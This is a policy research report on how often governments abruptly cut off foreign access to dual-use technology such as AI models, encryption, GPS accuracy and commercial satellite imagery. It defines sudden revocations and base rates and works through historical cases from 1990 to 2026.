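# How often governments suddenly cut off foreign access to dual-use technology, and what that implies for AI

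## What counts as a sudden revocation of access, and what is a base rate?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military or security uses. Examples include encryption software, satellite images, advanced chips and AI models. Governments control trade in it mostly by requiring sellers to get a licence before they export it. Now and then, a government abruptly takes away a technology that foreigners already use, or bans a foreign technology that its own residents already use. Anyone who depends on another country's technology faces this risk, so a forecast of how AI will spread across borders must include an estimate of how likely it is.

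Two American cases show how widely the warning before a cutoff can vary. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That evening the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The law against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok gave 270 days' warning. President Biden signed it on 24 April 2024, and the ban was due to begin on 19 January 2025, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*.

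### Three tests

A *sudden revocation* is a government act that, within 30 days of notice, ends either lawful access that foreign users already had or its own residents' existing access to a foreign product. The June 2026 order meets this definition, but the TikTok law does not.

Requiring prior access excludes much of ordinary export control. A foreign laboratory that applies to buy a chip and is refused, for example, has not lost access to anything. The same order can also revoke access for some people without affecting others. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so for nearly every foreigner the June order took away only Fable 5.

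A licence that expires is different from one that a government withdraws, as Chinese law shows. Under CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, a licence for a single export lasts at most a year and a general licence at most three. Both parties know the end date from the start, so expiry counts as a lapse. But the commerce ministry may also tell an exporter to stop using a live licence when circumstances change, and may then withdraw it if it finds a significant risk to national security, which counts as a revocation. A refusal to renew is harder to classify. On a strict reading it is a lapse, even if years of routine renewals had led the user to expect another.

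The second test is whether the government's act ended access, meaning that goods or services that used to flow have stopped. President Trump issued an executive order against TikTok in August 2020, but a court blocked it before it took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Nobody lost the app, so the episode counts as an attempt. A new licence requirement can pass this test without a formal ban. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that China's licensing requirements have in some cases amounted to a de facto ban, and European importers have complained of long approval times.

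The 30-day threshold is a convention. It picks out cases in which most organisations would struggle to find, buy and install a replacement before losing the old system, but 35 days' notice differs little from 25. It is therefore worth recording the actual notice given in every case, including those the threshold excludes.

### Who ends the access

A *supplier-side cutoff* is a revocation ordered by the government of the country that supplies the technology. The June 2026 order is an example, because the American government acted against foreign users of an American product. In a *host-side ban*, the government of the country where the users live acts against a foreign product, as the United States did with TikTok. A supplier government is usually worried about what foreigners might do with the technology, while a host government is usually worried about what the foreign owner might do through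 it.

In a *company withdrawal*, a firm chooses to stop serving a country or customer without a government order requiring it to. For example, a software firm might close its customers' accounts in a country because it can no longer collect payment there. The users still lose the product, but a count of government acts should exclude the case. Including it would overstate how often governments cut off access and obscure the separate risk that companies withdraw on their own.

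The line between a cutoff and a withdrawal can blur because governments can put pressure on firms without ordering anything. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes several kinds of letter that companies receive from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls. In a "Project Guardian" request, BIS asks a company to scrutinise dealings with a particular party and to turn down any order it finds. The request is not binding, but if the company fails to do its checks, BIS will hold that against it in any later enforcement case. An *is-informed letter* is binding and immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking. Dropping a customer after an is-informed letter therefore counts as a supplier-side cutoff, while dropping one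 after a Project Guardian request counts as a company withdrawal, even though the company acted under government pressure.

Firms also sometimes cut off more people than the order covers. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody, including Americans. The foreigners' loss of access was a supplier-side cutoff. The case description should mention that Americans lost access as a side effect, but this does not change how the case is classified.

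### The legal tools

An *export licence* is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign user. The United States has jurisdiction over many items that do not need a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this jurisdiction covers US-origin items anywhere in the world, with some exceptions such as published material. It also covers many foreign-made goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, commonly 25%. The Commerce Department can therefore stop many goods that move freely just by adding a licence requirement. China now asserts similar jurisdiction over re-exports of Chinese items, which according to SIPRI only the United States had done before.

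Technology can also be exported without crossing a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Releases to permanent residents of the United States are also exempt, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*. The rule developed around laboratories and engineering firms, where a foreign colleague might read a controlled design. Whether typing questions to an AI model involves a "release" of anything is open to dispute, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the deemed-export theory is a poor fit for AI models.

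The US *Entity List* restricts exports by recipient. It names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods and technology without a licence, and for some of them the requirement covers everything under American export jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about weapons programmes, and has since added activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy as grounds for listing, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016). Suppliers can still apply for a licence, but applications usually face a presumption of denial. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review each change to the list, and BIS publishes it. A listing can take effect immediately, though the government can ease its effects. After listing the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, BIS issued a temporary general licence in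 May 2019 that let certain dealings continue.

Is-informed letters are faster and much harder to see. Commerce does not publish them, and they often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They can cover items that were not previously controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before its broad October rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). In *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), BIS made clear that, under its main weapons-related controls, a company that receives a notice while a shipment is in transit may not complete the delivery without a licence.

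The June 2026 order took this form, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the law required no such review (S&P Global, 2026). That partly explains how a widely used product could become unavailable in one evening. By contrast, several departments must review an addition to the Entity List before it is made.

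*Economic sanctions* are a separate body of law, which the US Treasury administers. They restrict dealings with particular countries, organisations or people, largely regardless of the product. A firm may therefore have to close a sanctioned customer's account even though its software needs no export licence for other customers.

A government that wants to ban a foreign product may have no power over the supplier, so it usually regulates companies at home. The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes one such law, which forbids app stores and hosting companies in the United States from providing services to distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless its American operation is no longer under Chinese control.

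### From a list of cases to a base rate

To estimate how likely the next revocation is, a forecaster needs a *base rate*, not just a complete list of past revocations. A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of opportunity in a stated set of comparable past cases. These cases are the *reference class*. The amount of opportunity is the *exposure*, such as the number of years foreigners had access to a technology.

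In a hypothetical example, ten countries have each sold a seabed-mapping service abroad for 20 years, which makes 200 supplier-years of exposure. Governments have cut off foreign customers four times, each in a different supplier-year. The base rate is four in 200, or 2% a year for any one supplier.

Anybody searching old newspapers would find those four cutoffs quickly, but nobody wrote a story about the other 196 supplier-years, in which the service ran as usual. The rate also depends on those years. If the ten countries had sold the service for only two years each, the same list of four cutoffs would give a rate of 20% a year, ten times as high.

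The choice of reference class can change the answer just as much. Suppose three of the four cutoffs came during the 20 supplier-years when a supplier was in an open dispute with one of its customers. The rate is then 15% in dispute years and about 0.6% in all other years, so the overall rate of 2% describes neither well. But narrowing the class makes the estimate less reliable, because the 15% rests on only three events, and one more or one fewer would change it by five percentage points. Forecasters who already know where the cutoffs occurred can also choose a class that gives almost any rate they want, so they need to define the class before counting the cutoffs.

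The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose each of the ten suppliers served 15 countries and each cutoff hit just one of them. The risk that a given customer country loses a given supplier is then four in 3,000, or about one in 750 a year. A ministry in one of those countries needs this figure, while an insurer covering a supplier's foreign sales needs the 2%. Both come from the same history, but using one in place of the other would be wrong by a factor of 15.

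Real records are less complete than the invented one. Governments order some cutoffs by secret letter, so a count from public sources misses some of them. The exposure is also uncertain, because it is often unclear when foreigners first had real access to a technology or how many of them relied on it. For host-side bans, the exposure is the years in which residents of a country used foreign products that their government could have banned.

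### The facts to record for each case

Comparing a satellite operator with an app store requires the same facts about both, and seven facts are enough for most purposes.

| Fact | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Supplier | The firm or agency that provides the technology, and its home country |
| Users hit | The people or organisations that the order named, and those who in fact lost access |
| Legal tool | The licence requirement, listing, letter, sanction or ban that the government used |
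| Trigger | The event that prompted the act, with the official reason kept apart from reported ones |
| Notice | The time between the order, or its announcement, and the loss of access |
| Duration | The time from loss of access to its restoration, or to today if access has not returned |
| Ending | How access came back, for whom and on what conditions, or the fact that it has not |

The trigger is often the least well-supported entry because governments may give no public reason. The letter to Anthropic, for example, contained no specific details of the security concern behind it. Notice needs to be recorded carefully because an order can take legal effect at a different time from the actual loss of access, which is what the definition counts. The June order took effect immediately, but Willison still had access into the evening.

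A cutoff's final duration is unknown while it is still in force. One that began two years ago may end up lasting ten. Leaving these open cases out of an average makes cutoffs look shorter than they are, because long cutoffs are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting open cases at their current length also understates the average, though by less. It is safer to mark them as open and report how many closed cases ended within a week, a month or a year, alongside the number still open.

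## Were encryption and accurate GPS ever taken back after foreigners had them?

The United States restricted strong encryption and accurate satellite navigation from the start, then released both to most of the world within four months of each other in 2000. Accurate GPS has been available since, but after 22 years the US government cut off most customers in Russia and Belarus from American encryption software within about a week. For most of the time since 2000, the government could have withdrawn either technology but did not.

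### From munition to ordinary export

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and American law classed it with weapons. It was on the State Department's US Munitions List (Category XIII), so a firm needed an arms-export licence to sell it abroad.

Software firms got round the export controls by making weaker versions for foreigners. From 1992 the government gave quick approval to programs with keys of up to 40 bits, and Netscape later shipped its browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by Netscape's export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger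 machines. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a similar search for a 56-bit key would have taken him about 1,400 years. Netscape's foreign customers had never had the strong browser, so the government had no access to revoke.

The rules also covered source code, the human-readable text of a program. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that code is speech and that the government could not make him ask permission to publish it. A district judge agreed with him in 1996, and an appeals panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The case put pressure on the government but produced no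 binding precedent.

By then the United States had already moved all encryption except the specifically military kind from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Clinton's *Executive Order 13026* (1996) and a White House memorandum ordered the move on 15 November, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) carried it out on 30 December. Firms could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for investigators with legal authority to obtain a user's key.

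Clinton also provided for encryption to return to the munitions list, to the extent the law allowed, if Commerce could not maintain adequate controls under a future export statute. No president has used that provision.

The US lifted most of its controls on encryption exports on 14 January 2000. The Commerce Department let firms export encryption of any key length to non-government customers in most countries after a single technical review, and retail products could go to foreign governments too. Programmers could post freely available source code online as long as they told the government where to find it. Embargoed countries such as Cuba and Iran remained excluded.

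### Encryption after 11 September and after the invasion of Ukraine

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the government an obvious occasion to reverse course. Two days later Senator Judd Gregg called for encryption makers worldwide to build in a way for governments to read messages, and he planned a bill to require it. He dropped the idea within weeks. The USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed on 26 October, did not change the rules on encryption exports. Gregg's plan would also have weakened the products Americans used, so even if Congress had passed it, it would have been a poor example of cutting off foreigners.

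The United States did take back some access to encryption two decades later, from Russia and Belarus. American exporters of encryption software rely heavily on License Exception ENC, which lets them ship without applying for a licence each time. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Commerce first closed the exception to Russian government bodies and state-owned firms, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. About a week later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Imposition of Sanctions Against Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) limited the exception in both countries to civilian subsidiaries and joint ventures of companies from the United States and allied countries. Private local firms lost their eligibility even if they had no connection to the military, according to Orrick's *Expanded Controls on Encryption Software Exports to Russia and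 Belarus* (2022).

Anyone else had to apply for a licence, and Commerce's general policy was to refuse. It limited software updates in the same way. But it kept a separate exception for consumer devices, explaining that home servers would make it harder for the Russian government to control what its people heard.

The revocation was sudden. A private company in Minsk could receive American encryption software under the exception until 2 March 2022, when the rule took effect. The rule did not appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until 8 March. But export rules mainly govern deliveries, so programs already on Russian or Belarusian computers kept working. Their owners lost access to new copies, upgrades and security fixes, which harms a business more slowly than losing a service outright.

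The limits were still in force in January 2025, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2025). In November 2024, Commerce had eased them slightly for allied governments' embassies and consulates in the two countries. Encryption was one item in a package that also covered aircraft parts and much other technology.

### How the United States blurred GPS

A GPS satellite broadcasts the exact time and details of its orbit. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive, multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance, and calculates its position from the distances to at least four satellites. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so even tiny timing errors make the calculated position less accurate.

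The US military exploited this through *selective availability*, adding a constantly changing error to the public signal, chiefly by making the satellites' clocks appear to wander. A clock error of 100 billionths of a second throws off the measured distance by 30 metres. Military receivers could remove the error using secret keys that civilians did not have.

Provision for civilian use of GPS predates 1983, the starting date popular histories often give because President Reagan offered GPS to airlines that year, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Weeden (2025), a space-policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, finds that the programme had provided for civilian users since 1973 and that the Pentagon had announced a policy of civil access in 1981. Foreigners could therefore use the public signal from early on, but it was not accurate, so the period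 in which accurate GPS could have been taken back from them starts much later.

The US military once took accurate GPS away from civilians everywhere, after they had had it for about 11 months. In March 1990 it had begun adding deliberate error to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability. It suspended the practice that August, when it was sending troops to the Gulf and had too few military receivers. Thousands of soldiers carried civilian sets instead, and the error would have misled them too. The military switched the error back on in July 1991, after the war.

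This is the closest GPS has come to a reversal, but it is a weak example. The government had only ever promised civilians 100-metre accuracy, the satellite network was still incomplete, and nobody lost the signal. The episode therefore counts as a degradation rather than a loss of access.

During the 1990s users learned to correct the error themselves. In *differential GPS*, a station at a precisely known location compares its true position with the one GPS gives it, then broadcasts the correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a network for ships. The Department of Transportation's system used satellites to send corrections to aircraft across the country, so one federal programme was cancelling out another, as Weeden observes. The Pentagon saw these systems as a threat to national security.

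After nearly a year of argument between departments, the Clinton administration decided in March 1996 to end selective availability within ten years, which would give the military time to find other ways of denying GPS to an enemy. The government turned the error off at the end of 1 May 2000, nearly six years before the deadline. *Data From the First Week*, a set of measurements from reference stations as far apart as Argentina and China, shows that all the satellites dropped it within a minute or two. Predicted civilian accuracy improved from within 100 metres to within 20, according to the government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, and nobody had to modify a receiver.

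Turning selective availability off took two minutes, and turning it back on could presumably have been as quick. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000), a military commentary published later that month, predicted that the United States would turn it back on in a war, at least in the affected region.

The attacks on New York and Washington soon tested this prediction. Six days later, on 17 September 2001, the board that managed GPS announced that the feature was still off and that policy had not changed. It issued another reassurance on 21 March 2003, as American troops were invading Iraq. The government's history, *Selective Availability*, reproduces both notices. The first also said that GPS remained "responsive to the National Command Authorities", meaning the president and the defence secretary, so the government had not given up its power to change the policy.

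The United States began to give up this power on 18 September 2007, when it decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. The Office of Space Commerce describes this as making the 2000 decision permanent. But the satellites already in orbit still had the feature, and the first GPS III satellite did not launch until December 2018. For most of the quiet period, the United States could have brought the error back and chose not to.

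### Denying GPS to one region

The government's *Selective Availability* states that the military could not apply selective availability to a single region. This made it a clumsy weapon, because the United States could not make GPS less accurate for an enemy without making it less accurate for users worldwide.

The military replaced the worldwide error with local jamming. Jammers near a battlefield drown out the civilian signal on its own frequencies, while American forces navigate by a separate encrypted signal. According to an official text from May 2000, reposted by the farm-policy institute IATP, the military had already demonstrated ways to degrade GPS in one region without affecting users elsewhere. This made the worldwide error easier to give up. For foreign users, the switch-off is therefore better understood as a change of method, because the military kept a way to deny GPS in wartime,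 though over a smaller area.

Regional denial is also much harder to count. If selective availability came back, every GPS receiver on Earth would show it and independent stations would record the minute it happened, so we can be about as sure as possible that it hasn't been used since 2000. A jammed receiver doesn't show who is jamming it, and an army has no reason to announce that it is doing so. Interference is also common now. Weeden cites a 2024 report by OpsGroup, an association of flight operations staff, that false GPS signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia. The report attributes this to nearby armed conflicts and says airliners were not the intended targets.

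If the United States jammed its own civilian GPS signal over part of a foreign country, residents who lost the signal would have been cut off by the supplier without notice. They would also struggle to protect themselves, because American export controls restrict sales of the receivers that best resist jamming. The clean record covers the worldwide switch, but small, local denials are largely unmeasured.

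### Did the United States refuse India GPS in 1999?

The United States allegedly refused India GPS during the 1999 Kargil war, a claim Indian media have often repeated since. Pakistani troops had occupied about 130 Indian outposts in the mountains above Kargil, in Kashmir, that spring, and India fought for 74 days to drive them out.

Accounts differ on what India asked for. The Deccan Chronicle's *How Kargil War with Pak Propelled India to Elite Space Club* says the military wanted "GPS data for the region". EurAsian Times' *Backstabbed During Pakistan War, India ‘Ditches’ US GPS* says the Americans denied access to the system itself. ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) says India wanted GPS to find the Pakistani troops. GPS cannot do this, because it only tells a receiver its own location.

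The evidence for the story is thin. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* traces it to a 2014 *Times of India* article and qualifies it with "reportedly". C3S, a think tank in Chennai, quotes the director of an Indian space centre, but he was describing a general risk that some countries might deny service in a conflict. Lele (2016), a space specialist at India's main defence institute, was asked directly whether the denial took place and replied that open sources contained no official information, only a few media references.

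There is also good evidence that Indian forces used GPS throughout the campaign. Drawing on interviews with Indian commanders, Lambeth (2012), in *Airpower at 18,000’*, describes how the air force began the war with GPS in a single squadron, then bought hand-held sets on the open market and fitted them in its aircraft. Pilots approached a target whose coordinates they knew and released their bombs at a calculated distance from it. Some flew night missions in old MiG-21s with a stopwatch and a GPS receiver. Pakistan's director of air operations later credited the Indians with GPS-assisted bombing. None of this would have worked if the Americans had shut off the civilian signal over Kargil. Selective availability was on in 1999, but it blurred the civilian signal worldwide, so Indian pilots had the same signal as civilians in the United States.

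India may well have asked for something else and been refused, perhaps the accurate military signal or American satellite images of the mountains. India did not already have either, so a refusal would fail the test of prior access. The Kargil story should therefore be left out of a count of revocations, whichever version is true.

The story is often told as the origin of NavIC, India's own navigation system, though the dates fit only loosely. C3S dates the research programme's approval to May 2006, and the first satellite was launched in July 2013. By July 2026 only three of the satellites were working, one too few to give a position without help from other systems, according to Business Today's *Only three satellites left active* (2026). Lele told ThePrint that the Indian military still relies on GPS and Russia's GLONASS.

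### Did rival systems and free code make reversal pointless?

Taking a technology back achieves little if its users can switch to a substitute, and it makes them distrust the supplier. This could explain the years without a reversal, though for GPS it fits only the later ones, because in 2000 GPS had no full substitute. Russia had let GLONASS decay for lack of money, China launched its first BeiDou satellite only that October, and Europe's Galileo was still a plan. When the Pentagon left selective availability off in 2001 and again in 2003, most users had no alternative to GPS.

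Weeden describes a hope in Washington that a free and accurate GPS would remove other countries' reason to build their own systems, leaving everyone dependent on one that the US military controlled. On this account, the United States kept access open partly to gain power it could use later.

It did not work, because Europeans disliked the dependence itself. They had explored joining GPS and creating an international system, but the United States had blocked both. They launched the Galileo programme in 1999, and American attempts to talk them out of it only strengthened their support. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers objecting to a plan to place one of Galileo's protected signals directly on top of the new American military signal. The overlap was meant to make Galileo hard for the Americans to jam, since they would have had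 to jam their own signal too.

The United States and Europe settled their dispute in June 2004. Europe moved its signal, and both agreed to make their civilian services compatible and keep an open service free of charge. That December, the United States adopted a new policy aimed at having GPS compete with foreign systems. Weeden interprets this as an admission that it could no longer control the world's navigation.

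Many phones now use several satellite systems at once, so bringing back the old GPS error would mostly push people towards Galileo and BeiDou. Having these alternatives gives much less protection against jamming. Their operators placed the civilian signals in the same or neighbouring frequency bands so that they would work together, which means a single jammer can block them all and leave military signals untouched. Countries that rely on someone else's alternative may also not get full access to it. India offered to invest heavily in Galileo, but Europe refused it military rights, according to The Space Review's *India's indigenous satellite navigation system*.

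With encryption, foreigners had substitutes from the beginning. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP had spread abroad over the internet since 1991, and in 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a printed book, a form the export rules did not cover. By October 2000, when the United States chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard, no American rule could have stopped a competent foreign programmer from encrypting a message.

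The US Commerce Department cut off Russian and Belarusian firms from encryption products in 2022, even though free encryption code was already public. The cutoff could still hurt them, because a company that buys security software is paying for a maintained product with updates and support, and replacing that with free code takes time and skilled staff. Once code was published, a government could no longer expect a reversal to stop foreigners from using encryption at all, but it could still use one to make life harder for businesses in a hostile country.

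### What the quiet years are worth

Only two episodes in these histories took away something foreigners already had, and in the GPS episode they lost accuracy rather than access.

| Fact | GPS accuracy, 1991 | Encryption software, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The US military | Mainly American software firms |
| Users hit | All civilian users, including Americans | Most organisations in Russia and Belarus, apart from subsidiaries and joint ventures of US and allied firms |
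| Legal tool | Military operating decision | Narrower licence exception |
| Trigger | The Gulf War was over and troops no longer depended on civilian receivers | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with help from Belarus |
| Notice | The 100-metre limit was long-standing public policy | None; the main rule took effect six days before publication |
| Duration | Almost nine years | Nearly three years by January 2025, and still open then |
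| Ending | President Clinton ended the error for everyone in May 2000 | None by January 2025; eased for allied embassies in November 2024 |

By contrast, accurate GPS has gone more than 26 years without a worldwide reversal, and the general release of encryption held for 22 years for every country it covered. The two periods should be counted differently. A single decision controlled GPS accuracy for the whole planet, so 26 years amount to 26 chances for one government to change its mind. Multiplying them by the number of countries that use GPS would make the record look far stronger than it is. The number of countries does matter for encryption, because Commerce could withdraw it from one country at a time, and eventually did.

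The years without a reversal also come from technologies whose controls were already failing. Differential GPS was correcting the deliberate error in GPS signals before Clinton ended it, and strong encryption was circulating abroad before Commerce released it. A government has less to gain from reimposing controls that were already failing. The low rate of reversal is therefore a better guide to technologies that foreigners can copy or work around than to those with a single supplier that can choose its customers.

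## How often has satellite imagery been withheld from foreign customers?

According to every published account, the United States has never formally ordered a commercial satellite company to stop selling images. Foreign customers have still lost access to American images because the government bought up the supply, closed its own image library to one country, or asked a company to withhold images. Imagery is a useful test after encryption because foreigners cannot copy a satellite the way they could copy code. Customers keep the images they have already downloaded, but in a war they mostly need current ones, which only a satellite operator can supply.

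### Shutter control

*Shutter control* is the US government's power to interrupt or limit a commercial satellite's normal work under a condition of the operator's licence. Every American operator has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, since Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). The satellite-tracking site KeepTrack reports that President Clinton formalised shutter control in a 1994 directive, along with blackout zones and controls on distribution. The defence secretary asks for a limit, and Commerce imposes it on the company through a *limited-operations directive*, which can cover a particular area or period.

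By 2020 foreign satellites could produce much of the same imagery, so ordering only American firms to withhold it might have cost them sales without hiding anything. New licensing rules that year sorted satellites into tiers, partly by whether foreign sources already offered comparable imagery. The government could keep more authority over systems with no foreign equivalent, according to New Space Economy (2026). Any restriction had to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The Office of Space Commerce, the part of NOAA that handles the licences, calls this "hyper-tailored shutter control for emergencies" in its slides.

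Some satellites also had standing limits. Breaking Defense reported that operators of American constellations that could photograph the same spot more often than foreign competitors could had to give NOAA 48 hours' notice and get a waiver before imaging any area on a sensitive list. They could also watch any one target only for a limited time. The worry was that frequent pictures would reveal changes in activity at secret US sites. A limit that an operator accepts with its first licence does not count as a revocation, because later customers never had the access it rules out.

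Defense One reported in November 2023 that the government had never used shutter control, and Columbia Journalism Review reported the same in May 2026. The best witness is Doug Loverro, a former head of space policy at the Pentagon, which would have requested any order. He told Breaking Defense that officials never invoked the power because they did not know how much liability the government might incur. A broad ban would also probably have provoked a First Amendment lawsuit. Columbia Journalism Review considers this the smaller risk because the order would go to a satellite company, not a news publisher. The government could conceivably have issued a secret order, but a company that stopped selling images of a whole region would struggle to hide that from its customers.

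Loverro was commenting on a clause in the contracts of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the American spy-satellite agency, which also buys commercial images. He called the clause shutter control "by another means", and said the government had bought images on similar terms before the NRO took over buying them in 2017. A company that wants the government's business thus agrees in advance to limits that officials hesitated to impose by regulation.

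### Buying every picture of Afghanistan

When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country at high resolution. The Pentagon bought all of its available time there. According to KeepTrack, which calls the tactic "buy-to-deny", the deal gave the National Imagery and Mapping Agency exclusive rights to the images. Press reports at the time put the price at about $1.9 million a month, and the arrangement lasted about two months.

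A foreign newspaper or aid agency could order a picture of Kabul in September but not in late October. The government had bought the images instead of having the Commerce Department issue a directive, so the operator was paid and had no grievance to create a liability problem. This worked because only one satellite's images were for sale. By 2026 researchers could order images from Airbus in France or from resellers in Germany, South Korea and Australia, so a government trying to repeat the purchase would need sellers in several countries to agree.

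### Images of Israel and Gaza

Congress has restricted images of one country, Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, in force since 1997, bars American companies from distributing images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign sources. NOAA long set the limit at two metres, so each pixel covered a square of ground two metres across and a car filled about two pixels. In 2020 it lowered the limit to 0.4 metres, so a car now fills about 50 pixels.

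This law also took away no existing access. It came before Ikonos, so foreign customers had never been able to buy sharp American satellite images of Israel. The limit depends on what foreign firms sell, so it tends to loosen as their satellites improve.

After war broke out in Gaza in October 2023, the American operators Planet Labs and Maxar began to limit or delay images of the region. Defense One reported that November that the US government would not tell companies to stop showing Gaza, so these limits were partial withdrawals by the companies. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told Columbia Journalism Review that the 2026 limits were "business as usual" and differed from earlier ones only in that the public knew about them. He may be right, but there is no public evidence of a government request in 2023.

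The country being photographed can also request limits. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared Russia would exploit them. Less than a year later, Ukraine lost access to satellite images.

### Ukraine loses an image library for five days

In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, then suspended Ukraine's access to a portal called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD). The portal holds commercial images that the US government has bought. NGA shares them with American agencies and more than 55 partner countries, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

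Ukrainian users seem to have had no warning. Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025) reported that users received messages saying their accounts were already blocked "due to an administrative request". The messages also told them to reset their passwords to get back in, which suggests that the text was generic. On Friday 7 March, Maxar confirmed that it had disabled the accounts and said the government had made the decision. NGA said it was following the administration's directive on support to Ukraine.

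Ukraine regained access on 12 March, one day after talks between the two countries ended the pause in military aid, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine had been without the portal for about five days.

The suspension affected one system. Industry sources told Breaking Defense that the NRO had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine. Maxar also said, in a statement carried by Arab News, that it had contracts with dozens of allied and partner governments and that each customer decided how to share its own data. Another government could therefore have passed its images on to Ukraine.

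This was still a supplier-side cutoff, because the American government ended Ukrainians' lawful access without notice. But the United States withdrew access it had been providing for free, and did not forbid anyone to sell to Ukraine. Because it controlled the accounts, it needed no export rule, sanction or licence condition, so the case would not appear in the records of export-control agencies.

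### The Middle East in 2026

Planet Labs imposed a much larger restriction in three steps after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, journalists used commercial images to show damage at American bases and to trace a strike, probably by an American missile, that killed about 175 people at an Iranian girls' school. On 6 March Planet announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On 11 March it extended the hold to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region taken since about 9 March.

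The last step also covered archived images. Under the 14-day delay, pictures taken up to about 21 March should already have been available, so Planet appears to have withdrawn nearly two weeks of images it had released.

Planet presented the March holds as its own decisions, made after consulting experts inside and outside government. In its April email, however, Planet wrote that the government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". But Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying access controls it had for years reserved the right to use (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The Pentagon would not say whether it had made the request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

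The email describes a request, and it is better evidence than some trade press reports, which describe something closer to an order. SatNews (2026), for example, called Planet's notice a "directive" and wrote that images were now subject to Pentagon review. Accounts from as late as November still describe requests, and no order is known.

A satellite company has strong reasons to grant such a request. The US government is these firms' largest customer, according to a *New York Times* essay by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, which Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises. In the quarter it reported in June, Planet earned $94.2 million, about three-quarters of its revenue, from defence and intelligence customers from all countries, according to figures in Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase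 in Q1 revenue* (2026). If Planet's government contracts contain a clause like the one Loverro described, the request may also have had more legal force than the word "voluntarily" suggests. On the public evidence, though, Planet itself withdrew access under government pressure.

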